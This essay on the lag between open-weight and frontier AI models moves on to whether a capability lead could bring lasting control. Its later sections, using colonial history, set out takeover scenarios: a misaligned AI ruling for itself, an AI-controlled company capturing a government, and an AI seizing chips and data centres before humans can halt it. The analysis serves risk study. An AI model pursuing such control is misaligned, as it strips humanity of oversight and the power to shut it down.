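The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in May 2026 that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. Developers can train models to do well on public tests, which makes the models look stronger than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

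CAISI combined its results with a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty d, the chance of success is

**p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − θ))**

The odds of success are then e^(θ − d), so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

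The difficulty of a test affects how visible that advantage is. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. But on tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 99% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.9% of the time, so the two would get nearly the same score on a test of a hundred such tasks. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models get nearly everything right.

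CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains a good example of how far behind AI followers are. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview is a closed model that Anthropic announced in April.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (SMT 2025) | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
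| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on a web browser's code (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Taking all its tests together, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, although GLM-5.2 appears to have caught up if you look only at the first two rows.

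### Whether the lag has changed since 2023

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months and 7 points since January 2023. Its newer estimate of four months and 8 points is only slightly higher, and the 90% confidence interval for the newer gap in points runs from 7 to 11. Raschka's release-day lags show no clear trend either. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

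Other analysts disagree about how the lag changed in between. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) estimates that it peaked near ten months in December 2024 and then fell to between two and three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at its smallest in January 2025. Both could be nearly right, since DeepSeek-R1 came out that January and would have cut the lag sharply. The index yaroslavvb used also relies on today's hard tests, on which all the older models score badly, so its ranking of those models is unreliable.

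Dborin finds in *Prediction* that the average lag has stayed just under five months, shrinking for coding and growing moderately in most other subjects. In the post's full title, Dborin predicts the release of a frontier open-source model on 3 December 2026. The best open model was three months behind on that day, by Raschka's measure.

Hacking is the only skill for which a government body has reported that the gap has clearly narrowed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that two open-weight models released in 2026 lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 separate exercises, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model four months older. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one that would take a human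 expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older.

UK AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would soon match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought in April. A later estimate suggests that the gap has not narrowed further. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that the newer GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

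Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. Someone with a good home computer could therefore run models at most about a year behind those in the largest data centres, at least on benchmarks.

| Follower | Measured by | Period or date | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
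| Open-weight models | Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Best open-weight model, Chinese | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Best American open-weight model | Raschka | December 2026 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | April 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | June 2026 | 6 months |
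| Open-weight models, hacking | UK AISI | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking | Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Models for consumer graphics cards | Epoch AI | August 2025 | Up to 12 months |

### What four months is worth

METR's time horizons currently double every 3.6 months, so with Epoch's four-month lag, the ratio of the frontier's time horizon to a follower's is 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2. If the best public model can complete 27-hour tasks half the time, a follower four months behind would complete tasks of about 12 hours equally often. This assumes that followers are as far behind on METR's tasks as on Epoch's index, and that the frontier's time horizon kept doubling at the same rate throughout those months. With CAISI's eight-month lag, the ratio would be about 4.7.

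Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) did a similar calculation directly on METR's data. It found a lag of 4.4 months but a ratio of only 1.74, because it used a longer doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag means a ratio of 2.3. Mozilla also found that the horizons of open models were doubling every 3.9 months. If both of Mozilla's rates had lasted, open models would have caught up in about eleven months. METR's newer doubling time for the frontier is shorter than either of Mozilla's, so open models are probably no longer improving faster than closed ones.

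Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, is 93 days behind the frontier, which converts to a ratio of 1.8 between the frontier and the model. That is about the same relative gap as a gunmaker would have if he were forty years behind a frontier that advances by 1.5% a year.

The ratio has probably grown since 2023, even though the lag has hardly changed. A three-month lag at METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 gives a ratio of 1.6, compared with 2.2 now. The difference is within the uncertainty of the estimates, but faster progress at the frontier would have raised the ratio even if the lag had stayed the same.

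### How followers catch up

Followers can learn most easily from what other developers publish. Developers describe some of their methods in papers, and rivals can learn which approach is worth trying even from an announcement with few details, like OpenAI's for o1. Followers that release their model weights also give one another a starting point. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

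Followers can gain unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed, by hiring people who have it. In 2025 Meta recruited several researchers from OpenAI with very large pay offers, much as France once recruited English cotton workers. Followers can also steal technology. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Stolen model weights would help a follower even more, because a thief with enough chips could run the model at once.

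In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need to know how the stronger model learned to answer. This works even on closed models, because customers can see the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, forbid customers to use those answers to build competing models.

### The dispute over distillation

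Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on the output of American models, a practice known as distillation. An unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

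The documents are good evidence that distillation is common, but not of how much of China's progress it explains. The test results don't settle this either. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's. This could be because the model imitated American models' answers without acquiring all their ability, but it could equally be because DeepSeek trained it for the benchmarks it had chosen.

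Hacking is a slightly better test. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the most recent frontier models on hacking tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why. This is plausible because American developers try to block requests for help with attacks, which leaves rivals with few examples to train on.

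GLM-5.3 is at least a partial counterexample. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected users, mainly so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had a similar model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind about five months later. Its developer, Z.ai, is unlikely to have had much access to Mythos Preview. Z.ai could have learned from GPT-5.5, which was sold to the public, but OpenAI's safeguards would have made that harder.

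The claim that distillation is one factor among several therefore has better support than the official's view. If distillation were the main way followers catch up, American developers could lengthen the lag by restricting who may use their best models, but such restrictions would achieve much less if followers depend more on published research and their own work.

### Fewer chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, often with far less compute. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, five months after GPT-5, and it scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, close to GPT-5's 150.0. It used perhaps an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. Epoch estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 calculations for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 estimate is much less certain.

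A follower can do this because methods improve and it avoids some of the leader's failed experiments. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, also helps, and Reuters notes that it could make the chip restrictions less effective. But a follower still needs chips to run a model for millions of customers or to run large numbers of AI researchers.

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

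This comparison covers only two sites, not whole countries, and a developer can rent chips in several places. Still, a shortage on this scale would hurt much more once AI does most of the research. At present, a Chinese company can partly make up for scarce chips with good engineers. If both sides used equally capable AI researchers, a company with 7% of the leader's compute could run only 7% as many of them. The short lags of recent years arose while people still did much of the work.

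### Models nobody outside has seen

These lags are all between public models. If a leader uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower releases its own immediately, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low for this reason, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

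So far leaders have had a strong reason to release good models, because they earn nothing from models that customers cannot use. That reason would weaken if a model were worth more for research inside the company than as a product. A leader might then release only older or weaker models. Followers could match each release within a few months and appear to be keeping up, even as they fell further behind the leader's unreleased models.

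Government testing could correct some of this. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. But testers can measure only what a company lets them use, and most followers have no such access to the leader's models.

### Secrecy without human staff

Kokotajlo had earlier doubted that human spies and leakers could work 100 times faster just because research did. In a later exchange with Davidson about one country outgrowing the rest, he went further and argued that leaks would become much rarer. Today thousands of employees know their company's secrets, and any of them can talk, take another job or work for a foreign government. If AI systems did all the research inside a data centre, hardly anyone would know the important details, and a foreign government could not plant a human spy among the researchers. Kokotajlo also expected the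 leader's AI to be better at defending its computers than a follower's AI at breaking into them.

Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they accounted for only a small share of how technology spreads. Companies spread far more technology by selling products and publishing results. AI companies would still want to sell their services abroad, and foreign firms could use those services to study and adapt American technology. If designing something new became 100 times faster, copying it should become much faster too, because whoever copied it would also have AI and could start from a finished product.

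Kokotajlo and Davidson had been imagining different followers. Kokotajlo's relied mostly on humans, or on AI from six months earlier, while Davidson's could use AI nearly as good as the leader's. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, AI eventually speeds up progress in algorithms 100-fold. At that point, a project six months behind does not yet have AI that matches the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that in such a scenario six months might mean a million-fold gap in effective compute. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He accepted that a follower's attempts to copy could then be too slow.

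Whether foreigners could rent nearly the best AI would depend on competition. Davidson pointed out that if two American companies were almost equally advanced, each would want foreign customers and find it hard to refuse them. A company without rivals could forbid customers to use its AI to copy the company's inventions. Kokotajlo expected such a company to keep its best AI for itself and sell the second-best.

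Davidson is right that sales matter more than spying today, and the measured lags are consistent with that. But selling AI services helps a follower catch up only if the leader sells something close to its best. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows that a leading company will sometimes hold back its best model, even without the motive an intelligence explosion would provide.

### Whether copying has kept pace

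Since 2023, the frontier has advanced faster, yet the best open models have stayed about the same number of months behind. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes them as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep gaining the ability to do new and more valuable tasks. In the Nelson–Phelps model, a stable four-month lag at the current pace implies a diffusion rate of about 200% a year, some fifty times the historical 4%. As before, this rate counts followers' own research as copying.

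Accelerating research could widen the gap well beyond its current ratio of roughly two. If the frontier's doubling time fell from 3.6 months to one month, a four-month lag would mean a 16-fold gap. To keep the ratio at 2.2, followers would have to cut their lag to about five weeks, which is less time than leading developers now spend on a single large training run.

Followers could manage that only by learning of the leader's new methods much sooner than they do now. Until now they have learned of new methods fairly soon, because leading companies sold their best models within months of building them and employed thousands of people who could change jobs. An intelligence explosion would give a leader the means and the motive to stop doing both.

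## From a capability gap to lasting control

If a leader in AI stopped its rivals from learning its methods, its lead would probably grow, but it would not necessarily be able to rule anyone. Colonial history gives some idea of how large a lead conquest required, but colonial rulers often left long before their subjects had caught up.

### The lead that domination requires

Kokotajlo, whose model of hoarded ideas explained how one project might pull ahead, also estimated how large a lead it would need to take over the world. He borrowed the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. In his judgement, the strongest state was on several occasions in the past 300 years at least 400 points stronger than the whole world had been thirty years earlier. His example is the Germany of 1939 against the world of 1910. By this estimate, a state thirty years ahead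 of everyone else could have taken over the world.

Much of Kokotajlo's evidence is naval. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete about a decade later. He thinks a single ship of each new type could have beaten a combined fleet of the old type. He also expects that planes thirty years newer than their opponents would win until they ran out of ammunition. For the colonial era, he argues that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other powers had not resisted.

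The growth rates Hoffman collected imply smaller advantages. Infantry range grew 1.5% a year, which gives a ratio of 1.6 over thirty years. The ratio is about 4 for field artillery and about 10 for torpedo range. But averages like these don't show thresholds, and Kokotajlo is right that a new weapon can make older ones nearly useless. In March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two wooden warships in an afternoon while their shot bounced off its armour. This advantage lasted one day because the Union had built an ironclad too. The two ironclads fought the next morning, and neither could sink the other.

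He then scales the thirty years down, arguing that if AI progress resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

Faster research would shorten the lead needed for domination in proportion only if states also built new weapons and learned to use them that much faster. In the past, this took armies decades. The formula ln R = g × T relates the capability ratio R to the growth rate g and the time lag T, so when g is ten times higher, a tenth of the lag produces the same ratio. Thirty years of progress in field artillery gave a ratio of about 4, and METR's time horizons now grow fourfold in about seven months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier, but it would be absurd to conclude that the United States could therefore conquer China, because completing tasks four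 times as long does not give an army four times the firepower.

Kokotajlo conjectures that the lead needed for domination shrinks in proportion as the pace of new ideas increases. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he supports this by arguing that a thirty-year lead was plausibly too small for domination for much of human history, but has plausibly been enough since the Industrial Revolution. He still stood by the conjecture, but had no data showing that the required lead had shrunk proportionally.

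### Supplies, coalitions and size

Kokotajlo's German example also drew an objection about logistics. Nobody in 1910 produced enough fuel or steel of the right quality for an army of 1939, so its tanks would soon have stopped. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its supplies ran out, or could have reorganised its economy within a year or two. Nobody can test this, but the objection also applies to AI. A developer with the best model in the world still needs chips and electricity, and others produce most of both.

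Rival powers were a larger obstacle. No state got thirty years ahead of all the others during the Industrial Revolution, and the few leading states kept one another in check. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast Kokotajlo was answering, accepted that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He did not think a company could do the same. A project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about a hundred-thousandth of the world's income, and would have to double about seventeen times to match the rest of the world.

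Kokotajlo argues that small groups can take over large societies from within. In the *Review* he imagines a company, probably already controlled by its own AI, that takes over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some underhanded tactics. His favourite precedent is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men and ruled the Aztec capital within three years. But Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. This suggests that a technological leader can win with a fairly small force if it can recruit part of the population it wants to rule.

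Even a leader able to dominate may not try. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It had few of them at first, and it did not try to conquer the world.

### Independence without catching up

Mali became independent in 1960 without closing its income gap with Britain, which makes it a clear counterexample to the hopeful argument that domination ended because the gap closed. In 1800, long before the French conquest, Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's, though this figure is rough because it relies on estimates for West Africa as a whole. Today it is about a twenty-fifth. If its income per person grew at 2% a year, Mali would have needed about 80 years to reach Britain's 1800 level, and would need about 160 years to reach Britain's current level.

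Income is not the same as military power, and the gap in infantry weapons had narrowed much by then. But Mali gained independence through negotiation, without a guerrilla war. The remaining gap still mattered afterward. French troops returned in 2013, at the Malian government's request, to drive back armed groups that the Malian army could not stop. They left in 2022, after Mali's new military rulers had fallen out with France.

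Independence without catching up is good news for a follower only if whatever made the rulers leave would also work on an AI.

### Why stronger powers lose

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) starts from a puzzle in French Indochina. France held the region for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000, but by 1954 it had lost, despite sending nearly 200,000 troops after 1946. Vietnamese industry was still far behind France's.

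Mack explains such defeats by what each side has at stake. The weaker side cannot invade the stronger one's homeland, so the stronger side's survival is never in danger. The war is total for the people under occupation but limited for the occupier, which has to weigh it against everything else its citizens want. Politics therefore limits how many troops the occupier sends. Even at the peak of the Vietnam War, the American force there was less than 0.25% of the US population.

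To win, the weaker side therefore has to survive and keep inflicting losses until political opinion in the occupying country turns against the war. It doesn't need to destroy the occupier's army. Henry Kissinger, whom Mack quotes, wrote in 1969, "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." In Algeria, France eventually deployed 400,000 men and broke the rebels' organisation in the capital. The rebels never regained the military initiative, but the French army's use of torture helped create opposition in France, which conceded independence in 1962.

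Dictatorships are less exposed to this pressure but not immune, because their elites also disagree about what a war is worth. Portugal's rulers had been divided over their African wars for years when army officers overthrew the government in 1974. Nearly all of Portugal's African colonies were independent by the end of 1975.

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, objects that strong states often fight as if their survival were at stake when it isn't, and that Mack cannot explain why the weak have won more often over time. He studied wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong, and found that the weaker side won nearly 30% of them. His measure of strength multiplies population by the size of the armed forces, so it reflects little about technology.

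Arreguín-Toft attributes the results to how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy attacks or defends against armed forces. An indirect strategy targets the enemy's will. The weak side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the strong side through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly against civilians. Strong sides won 76% of wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy. When the strategies differed, the weak side won 63% of the wars, which lasted almost five years on average, compared with under three when the strategies matched.

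Mismatched strategies rose from 5.9% of these wars in the early nineteenth century to 22.2% after 1950. Applying his two success rates to those shares raises the weak side's expected victories from 26% to 33%. That increase is modest, so changes in strategy probably don't fully explain the trend.

MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, puts more weight on politics. Nineteenth-century colonial powers had determined governments, little interference from other states, plenty of local collaborators and the freedom to choose their battles. Their successors faced apathetic publics, hostile superpowers and a dwindling number of local collaborators. Colonial rule had also become less profitable and less legitimate.

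Two cases show how much this mattered. In December 1948 the Dutch captured the capital and the president of the Indonesian republic, yet a year later they recognised its independence. The United States had threatened to cut off the aid the Netherlands was using to rebuild after the German occupation. In India in the 1940s, a senior civil service of about a thousand people, roughly half of them Indian, governed nearly 400 million. Most of the soldiers were Indian too. After some 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in February 1946, Britain could no longer be sure that Indian forces would keep order, and it left eighteen months later.

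### Which of these causes could affect an AI

The table compares a state or company that rules through AI with a misaligned AI that rules for itself. The entries are judgements about what is likely, since neither case has happened.

| Cause of colonial withdrawal | A state or company ruling with AI | A misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| The public or the elite tires of the cost | Survives if many people share power | Mostly absent |
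| Rulers depend on local workers and soldiers | Fades as machines replace them | Lasts until machines can maintain themselves |
| Occupation costs more than it earns | Weakens if machines police people cheaply | Depends on what the AI wants |
| Rivals exhaust the ruler or help its subjects | Survives while strong rivals exist | Needs other powerful AI systems that favour people |
| Rulers come to see domination as wrong | Possible | Depends on the AI's goals |

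Mack's explanation is the hardest to apply to AI. A misaligned AI would have no conscripts to lose and no voters to turn against the war. The stakes would differ too. If people could destroy the data centres it ran on, the war would be total for both sides, and the AI would have strong reason to keep fighting. If they could not, resistance might do it so little harm that it had no reason to stop. Several AI systems with different goals might quarrel over resources as human factions do, but many copies of one system might not.

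Guerrilla warfare looks even less promising. Arreguín-Toft argues that it depends on the enemy's restraint, because it leaves farms, families and towns in the enemy's hands. In the nineteenth century, Russia defeated the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus partly by cutting down the Chechen forests where their fighters hid. In the South African War of 1899 to 1902, Boer commanders chose to fight on as guerrillas partly because they trusted British civility. The British put Boer families in camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. Colonial rulers usually wanted their subjects alive to work and pay taxes. An AI that needed neither labor nor taxes might have no practical reason for restraint.

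Dependence on human labour could restrain an AI for some time. Every AI system now depends on people to mine metals, build power stations and repair machines. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take four years to double even in an industrial explosion, which suggests that this dependence would not end quickly. But colonial rulers depended on local labour for generations without losing control, because they could pay or threaten enough people to keep working. An AI could do the same, and some of its workers might not know that they worked for an AI. Its need for workers would give people power only if enough of them jointly refused to work.

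Where the rulers are human, more of the old pressures remain, but AI could gradually remove them. The Portuguese officers could overthrow their government because it needed them to run its army. A government with loyal machines instead of soldiers could keep fighting an unpopular war and would have fewer people to fear at home.

### When humanity is the follower

The mathematics changes when the follower is people without AI. Their ability to reason, remember and learn barely changes from one decade to the next, so suppose that it stays constant while the leading AI improves at a steady rate g. Once the AI is ahead, the ratio gap after t years is

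**R(t) = R(0) × e^(g × t)**

If the follower doesn't grow, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's increases without limit for any growth rate g above zero, even if the leader's growth doesn't accelerate. At the current pace of METR's time horizons, the ratio grows about tenfold each year. The time lag is infinite, because the follower never reaches the leader's present level.

Colonised peoples already had the same kind of minds as their rulers, so they needed only weapons, training and factories, which they could acquire. People can also use many things an AI invents, such as a drug, but taking the drug doesn't make them better at designing the next one. In the Nelson–Phelps model, the diffusion rate could be high for an AI's products and almost zero for the ability that produced them. Genetic changes or brain implants might eventually raise human ability, though anyone enhanced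 before birth would take about twenty years to grow up.

People could catch up faster with the help of AI systems they trust. The follower would then be humanity together with its best trusted AI, and it could improve about as fast as the leader. Suppose developers need a year to establish that a new system is trustworthy, so the best trusted system is always a year behind the frontier. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the frontier system would be about 10 times as capable as the trusted one. If it doubles every month, the ratio would be about 4,000. To keep the gap to a factor of two, developers would have to finish their checks within a single doubling. Acceleration therefore has a large effect on this gap, although unaided people would fall behind even without acceleration.

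Trusted systems that are less capable than frontier ones might make up some of the difference if people ran far more of them. People might also use weaker systems to watch stronger ones, since checking work is often easier than doing it. Both approaches require people to control most of the chips, and an AI that had already taken over would have a strong incentive to take the chips first.

The other possibility is to halt the leader's growth. Setting g to zero stops the gap from widening but does not close it for people without AI help. Trusted systems that kept improving at their previous rate would close a one-year lag in a year, so a halt would help most if work on trustworthy AI continued during it. Governments and companies could impose a halt while they still controlled the data centres, but once an AI controlled the data centres, a halt would require its agreement. Physical limits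 would eventually stop its growth anyway, but probably at a level far above human ability.

### Why greater ability might not bring control

This does not prove that a more capable AI would end up in charge. Ability is only one source of power, and the cleverest people seldom run governments. An AI has to act through machines, money or people, and laws and owners control all of these today. Even an AI far better than people at research could still need someone's permission to move a ship.

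Extra ability also makes little difference in some contests. A child who has learned noughts and crosses can draw every game against any computer. Defence sometimes works similarly, because a defender only has to make an attack not worth launching, as small nuclear powers do. Humanity might protect itself by keeping the power to shut down data centres, even if it couldn't match the AI's abilities.

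A capable AI might also not try to rule. If developers gave it the goals they intended, it could be far more capable than everyone else and still do as people asked. If several systems had similar abilities, they might keep one another from taking over, as the great powers did.

These are good reasons to reject the idea that control follows automatically from a certain ratio. They are weaker reasons to be confident that people will stay in control, because the protections depend on people keeping things they have reasons to give away. A company that lets AI run its factories and security will often outcompete one that insists on human approval, and an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that does not. People could gradually give an AI control of the machines it needs through a series of profitable decisions, so it would not have to win a war to get them.
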